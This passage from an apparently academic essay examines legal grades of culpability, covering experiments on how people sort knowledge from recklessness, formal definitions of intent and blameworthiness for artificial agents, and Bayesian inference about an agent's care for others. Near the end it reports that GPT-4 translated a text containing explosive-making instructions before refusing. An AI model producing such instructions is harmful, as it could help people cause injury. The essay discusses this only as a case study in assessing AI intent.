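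The improvement is real, but it comes from moving recklessness further from certainty. "Practically certain" is easier to distinguish from "some risk" than from "very likely". Courts must still decide whether a defendant who thought the harm very likely acted knowingly or recklessly.

Better sorting also did not change how severely people punished each grade. With the revised definitions, the average ratings were 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness, 3.4 for negligence and 1.4 for blameless conduct. Knowledge and recklessness may have been rated so closely because the original reckless stories made John sound callous, since in some of them he "simply doesn't care". But Ginther and colleagues removed such phrases in their last experiment, and the relative punishments for the two grades still did not change. Many people seem to see the difference, at least when it is large,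 but don't seem to think it matters much. They would probably have some sympathy with Kavanaugh's view in *Borden* that the two differ only in degree.

(The people who sorted the stories were not the same people who rated the punishments, and in most American cases judges set the sentence. The ratings are evidence about moral opinion more than about what happens in court.)

### The uncle and the duffel bag

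Unlike jurors, these participants were told what John was thinking. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) had people infer his thoughts from the circumstances. The researchers used nine offences, such as selling alcohol to a minor and buying stolen goods, and asked what John knew about a fact rather than what he expected to happen.

In the drug-smuggling story, John is driving back from Mexico, where he has an uncle who mixes with drug dealers. In the version meant to show knowledge, he opens a duffel bag, sees the drugs inside and puts the bag in his car. In the reckless version, his uncle pays him a hundred dollars to take the bag across the border, his sister doubts that it holds a birthday present, and the uncle says with a wink that it's just coffee. In the negligent version, John carries a gift-wrapped parcel and believes what his uncle tells him about it.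 In the blameless version, he avoids his uncle altogether, but the uncle breaks into his car at night and hides cocaine in it.

Participants recognised knowledge 81% of the time and blamelessness 74% of the time. They did worse on negligence (53%) and recklessness (40%). For recklessness, 28% chose knowledge instead and 30% chose negligence. Ginther and colleagues don't count all of those answers as mistakes, because reasonable people can differ about how John interpreted a wink.

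People identified knowledge more often here than when the story spelled out John's thoughts, probably mainly because opening the bag is a visible act that settles whether someone knows what is inside. A person who is nearly certain that a harm will follow may act no differently from one who thinks it fairly likely. Participants also had one option fewer, because purpose rarely applies to existing facts, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.

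When people were unsure, they tended to assume that John was aware of the danger. Of those who didn't choose negligence for the negligent stories, about three quarters chose a more serious grade. In a second experiment, participants decided whether John was guilty under a law that mentioned no state of mind. About two thirds convicted on evidence meant to show negligence. For seven of the nine offences, about four fifths convicted on evidence meant to show recklessness, although real laws against such conduct usually require knowledge.

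*The Language of Mens Rea* describes a 2012 experiment in which the same tendency went further. Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley asked people about an employer whose workman is electrocuted during an emergency repair. In the reckless version, 35% of participants said the employer had acted intentionally, even when he had put the chance of injury at only 3%. People are generally more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is bad. *Belief States in Criminal Law*, a legal article that draws on such experiments, concludes that jurors consistently ascribe too much knowledge to defendants. On its account, the meanings of words like "belief" and "awareness" also change from case to case, depending on factors that lawyers have traditionally thought irrelevant.

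### Leaving "reckless" off the list

How people classify a harm also depends on which labels they have. In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, Mott and Solomon (2026) report experiments from 2017 that come close to testing what happens when an observer has only two hypotheses. Participants read about Joseph, a car thief who flees the police, crosses to the wrong side of a highway at about ninety miles an hour and kills another driver.

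One group could say only that Joseph had caused the death knowingly or not knowingly, and 73% chose "knowingly". When a second group read the same facts but could also choose "recklessly", 80% chose it and 17% chose "knowingly". Every participant had learned that Joseph would be guilty of murder only if he had acted knowingly, so a wish to see him convicted can't explain the difference.

A multiple-choice question pushes people towards the best-fitting label, so Mott and Solomon also asked about knowledge and recklessness in separate yes-or-no questions. The share who said that Joseph had acted knowingly fell from 58% without the question about recklessness to 34% with it. Most of that 34% also said that he had acted recklessly, so they had understood that they could say both. In another version, the instructions mentioned recklessness but people couldn't choose it, and the share who said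 "knowingly" still fell from 57% to 44%. Showing participants the legal definitions made no detectable difference.

The same thing happened one grade down. In a story about a racing driver who tries to squeeze past another car, 66% of people said he had caused a death recklessly, compared with 48% when the instructions also explained negligence.

Mott and Solomon conclude that the words themselves narrow in meaning when people have a neighbouring term in mind. They tested only two stories, on individuals who answered online and could not discuss the case as a jury would. But the 73% should concern anyone designing an observer that sorts cases into two categories, because most participants who lacked a word for Joseph's state of mind chose the more culpable of the labels they had.

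### Knowledge and recklessness in a brain scanner

Observers may struggle to separate knowledge from recklessness because there is no real difference between them. Iris Vilares and colleagues tested this possibility in 2017 by scanning the brains of 40 people as they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint in an imaginary smuggling task. Sometimes participants knew that the suitcase contained contraband. At other times they knew only that there was a risk, because the contraband was in one of several suitcases.

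Using the scans alone, a machine-learning classifier could predict with high accuracy which of the two situations a participant was in. Its accuracy depended on the size of the risks and on how much the participants knew about them. Some of the researchers later explained the experiment to lawyers in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (2020).

The result is decent evidence that certainty and awareness of a risk are different mental states, and that the legal distinction is not merely verbal. It doesn't show that the law draws the line in the right place. A classifier might also distinguish people facing a 20% risk from people facing an 80% risk, and nobody would take that as a reason to split recklessness in two. A scan also couldn't show that knowledge is *worse* than recklessness, which is where Shen's participants seem to disagree with the code.

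Scanning is even less useful for grading real harms. The participants knew the exact odds, and nobody got hurt. They were also scanned while they were deciding, so a court would need a scan from the moment of the crime.

### Belief, desire and what happened in the end

The legal grades combine what an agent believed with what it wanted, so they can't show which matters more to people. Fiery Cushman separated belief from desire in *Crime and Punishment* (2008). In one of his stories, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would burn her partner, and whether it did. The eight combinations include some that lawyers rarely see, such as one in which Jenny wants to burn her partner but believes the welding is harmless.

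People judged whether Jenny had acted wrongly mainly by her state of mind, and more by what she believed than by what she wanted. They also gave a good deal of weight to whether she had caused a burn when they decided how much to blame or punish her.

People give weight to what someone believed, which fits the way the law treats knowledge almost as severely as purpose. The influence of outcomes on their judgments is more of a problem for an observer, because a bad result can make someone seem more blameworthy without revealing anything new about them. If A gambles that B is away from the shared link, A has made the same choice whether or not B is there. B has reason to complain only if it was there, but it should expect the same behaviour from A either way.

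Cushman also found that people separate causes from intentions in an odd way. In another of his stories, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's food, falsely believing that the rival is allergic to them. People blamed the runner *less* if the rival then died from hazelnuts the chef had put in the meal than if he came to no harm at all. Cushman suggests that people use two processes, one in which they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and another in which they start from the act and consider the state of mind behind it. Once the hazelnuts explain the death, people looking for a culprit seem to disregard the runner.

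### What people ask when a harm was not intended

In the *path model* that Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe present in *A Theory of Blame* (2014), an observer who notices that something bad has happened first asks whether an agent caused it, and then whether the agent did so intentionally. The observer's next question depends on the answer.

- If the harm was intentional, the observer asks about the agent's reasons. Good reasons, such as a dentist's, can remove the blame entirely.
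- If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it. If so, the observer asks whether the agent had the capacity to do so, which includes being able to foresee it.

An agent that unintentionally caused harm is to blame only if it could and should have prevented the harm. The model uses this condition, which is close to Hart's test for negligence, to separate negligence from pure accident.

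Monroe and Malle tested the model in *Two Paths to Blame* (2017) and found that people who thought a harm was intentional based their blame on the agent's reasons, while people who thought it was unintentional based theirs on whether the agent could have prevented it. Participants took longer to respond when new information forced them to switch from one path to the other. An observer that misjudges intention at first can therefore recover, but has to go back and ask different questions.

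The model has no separate branch for a foreseen side effect, which may help explain why people punish knowledge and recklessness alike. If an observer decides that John intended the harm, in the loose sense in which people call bad side effects intentional, the knowing John and the reckless John have the same poor reason for acting. If the observer decides that the harm was unintentional, both had a duty to avoid it and both could have, since they saw it coming. The two are therefore judged the same way on either path. A negligent John is judged differently because he never saw the danger, so the observer has to ask whether he could have seen it.

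People seem willing to judge an artificial agent in much the same way. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer told 513 participants about a human, an organisation or a robot that knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. Participants' judgments of recklessness and blame were broadly similar for all three. But they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people don't want the humans behind a machine to escape blame.

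### The price of each distinction

The original sorting results give a rough measure of how reliable an observer's label is. Suppose John was equally likely to have been in either of two neighbouring states, and a participant who reads his story assigns him one of those two states. By Bayes' rule, the label is correct with the following probability.

| John was in one of these two states | Participant picks the more culpable label | Participant picks the less culpable label |
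|---|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | 90% | 78% |
| Knowledge or recklessness | 54% | 57% |
| Recklessness or negligence | 56% | 80% |
| Negligence or blameless | 86% | 85% |

A label that is right 54% of the time is hardly better than a coin toss. An observer that merged knowledge and recklessness into one category would classify about 80% of both kinds of story correctly and lose little reliable information.

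The revised definitions raise the figures for knowledge and recklessness only to 60% and 64%. They help much more with recklessness and negligence, where the figures become 72% and 86%. That distinction is easier to define clearly because it depends on awareness of a risk, which a person either has or lacks. Knowledge and recklessness differ only in degree, however the definitions are worded.

Confusing recklessness with negligence is also a more serious mistake than confusing knowledge with recklessness, by the participants' own standards. Their average punishments for recklessness and negligence were 1.4 points apart, compared with 0.1 for knowledge and recklessness. It would therefore make sense to spend more effort finding out whether an agent noticed a risk than exactly how large it thought the risk was.

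How hard it is to tell the grades apart also depends on the available evidence. If B finds a record showing that A checked the link and saw B there just before starting the fast job, that record helps B in the same way the opened duffel bag helped Ginther's participants. Without such a record, B would have to infer from an outage whether A had put the chance of harm at 0.3 or at nearly 1. Shen's participants were told John's thoughts in plain English, and most of them still couldn't reliably make that distinction.

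## Defining the grades for artificial agents

In an English murder trial of the 1980s, the judge reminded the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Ashton quotes the remark to draw a contrast with algorithms, because people can inspect the estimates an algorithm acted on. Inspection only helps, however, if someone has defined purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence in terms of things a program might contain, such as options, probabilities and payoffs.

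Computer scientists often write these definitions with a *causal model*, a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. For the shared link, the variables are A's choice of job, whether B is on the link, and whether B has an outage. In the model's one equation, the outage happens if A runs the fast job while B is on the link. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller changes one variable directly and works out the rest. If A is unsure whether B is on the link, it assigns a probability to each possibility.

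### How much difference the fast job made

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* starts from how much A raised the chance of the outage:

δ = P(outage | fast job) − P(outage | slow job), or 0 if this is negative

They then reduce the figure if the alternative was costly. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying himself is not much to blame for doing nothing. If the slow job costs A an extra c, then

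degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − c) ÷ N

Whoever makes the judgment chooses N, which can be any number larger than the highest cost in the problem. A larger N makes cost a weaker excuse. If A has several alternatives, its degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives.

The slow job lowers A's payoff by 3. If A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is on the link, and A can check at no loss, sparing B lowers A's payoff by only 0.9 on average.

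| A's situation | Degree if N is 30 | Degree if N is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A sees B on the link | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| A gives B a 0.3 chance of being there and cannot check | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| A gives B a 0.3 chance of being there and could have checked | 0.29 | 0.23 |

When N is 4, A is roughly three times as blameworthy if it can check, because it no longer has the excuse that it would have had to run every job slowly.

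The measure doesn't depend on what A wanted, so a spiteful A and an indifferent A get the same score. It also assesses one outcome at a time, so a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the one death, though most people think diverting it is permissible. The score is better read as how much the outcome depended on the agent than as a judgment of what the agent did.

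This measure gives an odd result when many agents act together. If twenty agents flood the link and each is confident that the others will, none of them makes much difference to B, so each has a degree near zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting in their own example, a fleet that empties a fishery. If they treat the fleet as a single agent, its degree is close to 1, but they leave open how to divide that among the boats.

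### If the outage were going to happen anyway

To define purpose, we need to know why A ran the fast job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test for intent by asking whether the agent would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other act would become just as good for the agent once that act was guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

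The three versions of A below can all see B on the link. Each figure is A's own payoff plus λ times B's.

| Why A runs the fast job | Fast job | Slow job | Slow job with the outage guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed is worth an extra 3 (λ = 0.05) | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Having B off the link is worth an extra 3 (λ = 0.05) | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Speed is worth nothing extra, but A is spiteful (λ = −0.05) | 8.5 | 7 | 8.5 |

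All three versions of A compare 8.5 with 7 and run the fast job. They differ only in the last column, which describes a case that never happens. If the outage were guaranteed whichever job ran, the version that wants speed would still prefer the fast job, so it doesn't intend the outage. The other two would no longer have a reason to prefer the fast job, so they do intend the outage.

Now take an A that is spiteful and also wants the speed. The fast job is worth 11.5 to it. The slow job is worth 8.5 with the outage guaranteed, and 10 with the extra speed guaranteed instead. Neither guarantee would change its choice, so under a test of one outcome at a time, it would count as intending nothing. The same problem arose with Louis and his two victims. Both papers solve it by defining the intended outcomes as the smallest *set* that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act. Here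 the set contains both the speed and the outage, since guaranteeing both makes the slow job worth 11.5. Requiring the smallest set excludes mere side effects. For the A in the table that only wants speed, guaranteeing the speed is enough, so the outage is left out.

The papers disagree about outcomes that the agent cannot control. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle this case correctly by adding that an agent intends the best of the outcomes it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues show that this condition fails for a video recommender whose reward depends on how long people watch. The best possible outcome for the recommender is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, that is the only kind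 of watching it intends. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice affected the outcome. They prove that, on their definition, an agent's decision causes whatever the agent intends to cause, according to the agent's own model of the world.

A slip needs a separate definition because the agent did not intend the act itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends an act if it had at least two options and expected this one to turn out at least as well as the others. If A chose the slow job as its best option and a fault started the fast one, A did not intend to run the fast job. They also discuss a climber who is so upset by the thought of letting his companion fall that he loses his grip on the rope. They would say he did not intend to let go, even if letting go would have suited him, because he had no other option at that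 moment.

If an agent can only intend an act when it has a choice, there is a loophole. Ashton, whose definition also requires a choice, imagines an algorithm that deliberately reduces its future options to one, so that it never technically intends what it does next. A definition that judges the agent's whole plan would include the earlier step of removing the other options.

### The harm that A knew about and did not want

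The A that only wants speed can see B and knows the outage is certain. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. They conclude that he did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if it were going to be destroyed anyway. They say they are defining only direct intent.

Ashton starts from criminal law and wants intent to include the side effect. Ashton's definition of *oblique* intent uses both of the tests that the Law Commission combined in 2005. An agent obliquely intends a result if it intends something else by the same act and thinks the result almost certain, either given the act alone or given that the act succeeds. A therefore obliquely intends the outage. This would be true even if A's launcher jammed half the time, because the outage would still be almost certain if A succeeded,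 as in the case of the insurance bomber with the unreliable bomb.

Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is less convincing. The agent must have a choice, be able to observe or infer the result, foresee that the act could cause it, and aim at it. But the aim can be implicit, and an agent has an implicit aim if it passed over another act that it thought less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts do the same in practice when someone fires a loaded gun at a person's head. Taken literally, though, the definition covers an A that thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is on the link, because A passed over the slow job, which was less likely to cause an outage. Nearly every reckless harm would then count as purposeful. It is better to treat passing over a safer option as evidence of an aim than as part of the definition.

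Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look only at the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives its action in every situation. They compare the chance of the harm under that policy with the highest and lowest chances that any reasonable policy would give:

intention-quotient = (P − P_min) ÷ (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 if the agent did all it could to bring the harm about, and 0 if it did all it could to avoid it. The denominator, P_max − P_min, is called the *scope of agency*. If it is small, the agent had little influence over the outcome, and the quotient is weak evidence.

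They tested this on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck had blocked the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the scope of agency rose to 0.52 and the quotient to 0.86, above their threshold of 0.75 for evidence of intent. A second driving program's quotient was 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which was still inconclusive. A third program scored 0.14, below the threshold of 0.25 for evidence that it was not trying to hit anyone.

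On the shared link, any A whose policy is to run the fast job when B is there scores 1, whether it wanted the outage, accepted it, risked it or never thought about B. Only the A that chose the slow job and suffered a fault scores 0. Likewise, a car that scores 0.86 may be trying to hit pedestrians or may just be in a hurry. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of intent is incomplete because they don't know what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), develops the same measure as a way to investigate harm after it has happened.

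For an A that sees B and runs the fast job only for the speed, the definitions therefore give very different results.

| Definition | Result for the outage |
|---|---|
| Degree of blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 0.9, if N is 30 |
| Intention (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | Not intended |
| Intention (Ward and colleagues) | Not intended |
| Oblique intent (Ashton) | Intended |
| Intention-quotient (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | 1, the maximum |

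Much of this disagreement is about the word "intention" and goes away if purpose and knowledge are defined separately. Ward and colleagues' test is a good definition of purpose, and Ashton's oblique intent is a good definition of knowledge. The intention-quotient is a useful screen for slips and bad luck, but it shouldn't have "intention" in its name.

### Double effect as a calculation

A test for purpose also makes it possible to apply the doctrine of double effect computationally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a model that Kleiman-Weiner and other colleagues published in 2015 and 2016, which uses much the same test to work out what an agent intends. To predict how permissible people will find an act, the model combines the agent's intention with the act's expected utility using a *noisy-or*, a formula in which each factor can produce the result on its own with some probability.

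The researchers compared the model with people's judgments of many moral dilemmas. More people approved of diverting the trolley when doing so would save more lives. More people also approved when the only person on the main track was the bystander's brother rather than a stranger. This suggests that people consider what the agent values as well as how many people die.

A simple yes-or-no version has two steps. If A would have no reason to run the fast job were the outage guaranteed, the outage is a means or an end, and A may not run the job. Otherwise, A may run it if the benefit outweighs B's loss. If A gains only 3 from speed, A passes the first step but fails the second. If the speed were worth an extra 100, A would pass both. If the extra 100 came instead from having B off the link, A would fail the first step, even though everyone's payoffs would be the same.

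The result also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the looped track, where the trolley stops only because it hits a man. The bystander intends the hit but not the death if the model has separate variables for them, and intends both if a single variable covers them.

This is the problem of closeness again, and it is worse for a machine that builds its own model. Such a machine could pass the first step at will by treating "B is off the link" and "B loses its work" as separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. A designer could turn that into a rule, but would have to stop the machine from learning to imagine such outcomes separately.

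### A threshold for recklessness and a standard for negligence

Purpose and knowledge depend on what is in A's model, but the lower grades depend on three probabilities. Let p be the probability A assigns to the fast job causing an outage, and q the probability a competent agent in A's position would have assigned. Let t be the highest risk of an outage that A may take for the fast job's benefit.

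| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The outage is among A's reasons for acting, however small p is |
| Knowledge | The outage is not among A's reasons, and p is close to 1, or would be if A's plan succeeded |
| Recklessness | The outage is not among A's reasons, and p is above t but not close to 1 |
| Negligence | p is not above t, but q is |
| Pure accident | Neither p nor q is above t, or A did not choose the act |

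(This simplifies the law a little. For example, a slip can be negligent if the agent should have fixed the faulty launcher.)

The Hand formula gives a t of 3 ÷ 30, or 0.1. But criminal recklessness requires a gross deviation from proper conduct. If that means taking twice the acceptable risk, t is 0.2 and an A that puts the risk at 0.3 is reckless, but if it means five times, t is 0.5 and the same A is not. Someone has to choose the multiple, because it can't be determined from A's memory. Ashton concludes that it is in many ways harder to stop an algorithm from being reckless than to stop it from intending harm, because the programmer needs an outside benchmark, which may change, and a ranking of how bad different outcomes are. A risk that would be acceptable for a broken window may be far too high for a death.

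Small risks also add up when software takes them repeatedly. If each job has an independent 0.5% chance of cutting someone off, the chance of at least one outage in 200 jobs is 63%. The Hand formula gives the same answer for one job as for 200, because the benefits add up too. But anyone using a fixed threshold has to decide whether it applies to each job or to the policy as a whole.

Negligence depends on q, which by definition isn't A's own estimate. For cases like the lazy doctor's, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever applies their definition replace the agent's estimate with a more suitable one. If A never thought about B, A's degree of blameworthiness is 0 using its own estimate and 0.27 using an estimate based on the schedule.

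It is much harder to say what a competent algorithm would have known than what a competent person would have. Jurors share a great deal of common sense with a human defendant but, as Ashton points out, not with an algorithm, which could be designed in many different ways. A court might have to ask experts what similar systems could do at the time. The standard could also rise quickly. Ashton discusses a proposal to hold human drivers and self-driving cars to the same standard, under which ordinary human driving would come to count as negligent as the cars improved.

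An outside standard is still necessary, partly because an algorithm might learn a false model that suits its goals. If A came to believe that nobody else ever uses the link, its p would be zero, and it would be perverse to excuse it for that reason.

### What a company could have found out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests a way to put a number on what an organisation should have known. The paper is about companies that use AI to search their own records, but the same approach could work for a single agent. It scores each procedure for finding out a fact by how quick and how reliable it is:

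score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + time taken ÷ reference time)

The organisation's score for a fact is the score of its best available procedure. If that score exceeds a threshold, the organisation counts as able to know the fact.

Suppose the reference time is ten seconds and the threshold is 0.8. If A can read B's status light in one second with a 2% error rate, the score is 0.89. If A has only the schedule, which takes ten seconds to read and is wrong 30% of the time, the score is 0.35. So A should have known that B was there if it could read the light, but not if it had only the schedule.

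Perrier uses the score to define several kinds of fault.

- An organisation has *actual knowledge* if it ran a good enough procedure and got the answer.
- It has *constructive knowledge*, meaning that it ought to have known, if it had such a procedure and didn't run it.
- It is *wilfully blind* if it suspected the fact and deliberately avoided a procedure that was almost free or almost certain to be right.
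- It is *reckless* if it relies on a procedure that its own tests have shown to be unreliable, such as a vision system for cars that engineers validated only in sunshine and then used in snow.
- It is *negligent* if it never built the systems it needed to discover important facts.

This is a promising way to find q, because it ties what an agent should have known to how hard the fact was to discover. It also lets the standard change with technology. For a simulation, Perrier wrote company records in which staff call price fixing "market harmony". A keyword search is likely to miss these records, but a search by meaning can find them, so a company with the better tool has less excuse for not knowing.

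The score is less useful for wilful blindness. A high score shows that A could easily have looked at the light, but not that it avoided looking. Showing avoidance takes other evidence, such as the manager's instruction in Perrier's example, which tells compliance staff not to run new checks until the next audit. The score also needs thresholds, which Perrier suggests regulators' guidance could supply. Recklessness also has a slightly different meaning here, since it concerns a company that trusts a bad source of information, whereas an A that gambles on B's absence may have an excellent estimate of the odds.

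### Are there any states of mind to grade?

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* is a 2024 article by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. If AI systems have no intentions, sorting their harms by state of mind seems a mistake. A falling tree is neither reckless nor negligent, and a variable called "probability" doesn't show that a program believes anything.

One reply is that the grades never required a human mind. Ashton notes that criminal law already applies to companies, and that crows bend wire into hooks and swarms of bees choose between nest sites in ways that most people would call intentional. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define intentionality by behaviour and explicitly exclude consciousness. They propose giving a system a score from 0 to 4 for each of purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt),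 commitment over time, and coherence. The average score places the system in one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. They estimate that an AI that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision might average 3.0, the second-highest level. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test.

An average is the wrong measure for grading a harm. A system that scores 3 on everything has the same average as one that scores 0 on foresight, 3 on coherence and 4 on the rest. The second system can't foresee the consequences of its actions, so it could hardly cause a side effect knowingly. The test might show how much supervision a system needs, but to decide whether it had been reckless, we would have to look at its separate scores and at what it did at the time.

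Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, keep the components separate. They use a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. These proxies correspond fairly well to A's reasons, p and q. Mukherjee and Chang call the result a legal fiction for tracing fault back to the people who built and used the system, and they don't want AI systems to become legal persons. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it sends out other AIs that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The programs can't be sued, and the user never asked for any copying. The law has used fictions to deal with similar gaps before. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund his master had given him, and creditors could sue the master for up to the value of the fund.

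These replies work well enough for prediction. B doesn't need to know whether A has experiences, only whether A's choices depend on an estimate of the harm and on how much weight A gives it. The replies are weaker as a defence of blame. When people condemn the farmer who burned his house down with his grandmother inside, they usually assume that he understood what her death meant, and a high score for foresight doesn't show that kind of understanding. Mukherjee and Chang avoid the problem by blaming only humans, but anyone who wants to blame the machine itself still has to answer the objection.

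### When the agent never predicts the harm

The replies don't fully meet a more technical version of the objection, which is that some systems make no predictions about outcomes. Suppose A learned by trial and error. Its designers let it run thousands of jobs, gave it a reward after each one, and left it with a table of the average reward for each job in each situation. This is a simple form of *model-free reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that Ashton notes has produced superhuman players of various games. A looks up its situation and picks the job with the highest average reward, so there is no p to find.

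If the designers rewarded A only for its own payoff, A's table gives 10 for the fast job and 7 for the slow one, whether B's status light is on or off. A has no information about outages, so we could call it negligent at most, and the fault seems to lie with the people who chose the reward.

Suppose they also fined A 2 for every outage. The table still gives 10 for the fast job when the light is off, but it gives 8 when the light is on. A still runs the fast job, since 8 is more than 7. (With a fine of 5, it would have learned to avoid the outages.) The fines for past outages lowered the value from 10 to 8, so in a sense A takes outages into account. But the table would look the same if the light meant instead that the link was slow and A's own jobs were worth less. Ashton argues that systems like this plan implicitly, because later rewards affect the values of earlier choices. That seems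 right, but A can implicitly plan to get 8 without knowing that somebody will lose their connection.

Ward and colleagues offer a second definition for agents whose beliefs we can't inspect. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, instead of calculating whether it would have a reason to change. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the right, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it had been trying to get the coin.

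The same method could show whether a learned A intends to disconnect B. If A still runs the fast job when B is already disconnected, causing the outage was not its reason for running the job. Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the agent acts optimally under every change to its environment and switches policies only when it strictly gains. Real systems meet those conditions only roughly. The method tests only for purpose, so it doesn't show whether A caused an unintended outage knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

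Language models illustrate the difficulty. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated it, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Applied mechanically, their test for intent implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. They suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the new sentence named the explosive, which would make the first translation something like negligence. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start and put helpfulness first until the new sentence led it to refuse, which would be closer to knowledge or recklessness.

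## What an observer gains from more than two hypotheses

B sees only what A does and what happens next. It can't look inside A or rerun A in an altered world, as Ward and colleagues did with the program that ran past its coin. To work out how much A cares about it, B also needs to know what A stood to gain and what A thought would happen.

### What one harmful choice reveals

On the shared link, A runs the fast job only if λ × p is below 0.1, where p is A's estimate of the probability that it will cause an outage. So if A knowingly caused an outage, its λ is below 0.1. If A put the risk at 0.3, its λ may be up to a third, and if A didn't foresee the outage, it may have almost any λ.

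The 0.1 is A's gain of 3 divided by B's loss of 30. If speed had been worth an extra 60 to A, even an A that cared about B as much as itself would have knowingly caused the outage. *Rational inferences about social valuation* (Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides, 2023) illustrates this with a woman who grabs your scarf. You will be angry if she wipes tomato juice off her face with it, but probably not if she makes a tourniquet for her bleeding child, although she stains the scarf either way.

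They also tested how well people can estimate λ from very little evidence. Participants watched an imaginary acquaintance make two choices about money, then predicted what the same person would do in five others. Each of the selfish acquaintances kept $60 in total and left the participant without $35, but they did it in different ways. One took $50 for himself when he could have given the participant $29. Another took $1 when he could have given $35. From each acquaintance's two choices, a statistically ideal observer would put the first one's λ at 0.36 and the other's at −0.49. People's average predictions were very close to the ideal observer's, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in two studies, and people were angrier with acquaintances whose choices implied a lower λ. (The money was hypothetical, and participants knew that a computer had made up the acquaintances.)

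An observer also needs a prior for λ, and its shape matters a lot. Quillien and colleagues used a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 1, fitted to participants' guesses about people whose choices they had not yet seen. If B used this curve, it would initially put the chance that A was spiteful at 29%. After A knowingly chose one outage, B's estimate would rise to 89%, because the curve has far more probability below zero than between 0 and 0.1.

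That seems much too suspicious. The participants guessed about choices that depend on whether λ is above or below some value between 0.1 and 2, so the curve below zero is an extrapolation. The curve is also a poor prior for software. If A's designers never gave it any reason to consider other users, its λ is exactly 0, but a smooth curve assigns no probability to any exact value. B should therefore reserve some probability for λ = 0, meaning indifference.

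### Ten rounds on two links

Suppose B sometimes uses a second link. For ten rounds, A can see which link B is on. A runs the fast job on its usual link in every round, including the four when B is on the second link. In the other six, B is on A's usual link and loses its connection each time.

With only two hypotheses, B can think either that A cares about it and keeps making mistakes, or that A is hostile and wants it offline. Suppose that a caring A floods B's link only by mistake, 5% of the time, and that a hostile A floods B's link 95% of the time, whichever link that is. An indifferent A would run the fast job on its usual link 95% of the time, whichever link B was using. The table shows how probable A's behaviour is under each explanation.

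| A's attitude to B | Six rounds with B on A's link | Four rounds with B elsewhere | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.05⁶, or 1.6 in 100 million | 0.95⁴, or 0.81 | 1.3 in 100 million |
| Hostile | 0.95⁶, or 0.74 | 0.05⁴, or 6.3 in a million | 4.6 in a million |
| Indifferent | 0.95⁶, or 0.74 | 0.95⁴, or 0.81 | 0.60 |

If B considers only a caring A and a hostile A, with equal priors, it ends up 99.7% sure that A is hostile. If B also considers an indifferent A, again with equal priors, the probability of hostility falls to about 1 in 130,000. Even a prior of four in a million for indifference would make it the most probable explanation.

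The binary B is so confident because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given. A hostile A would have had to slip in all four rounds that B spent elsewhere, which is very unlikely, but a caring A would have had to slip six times, which is even less likely.

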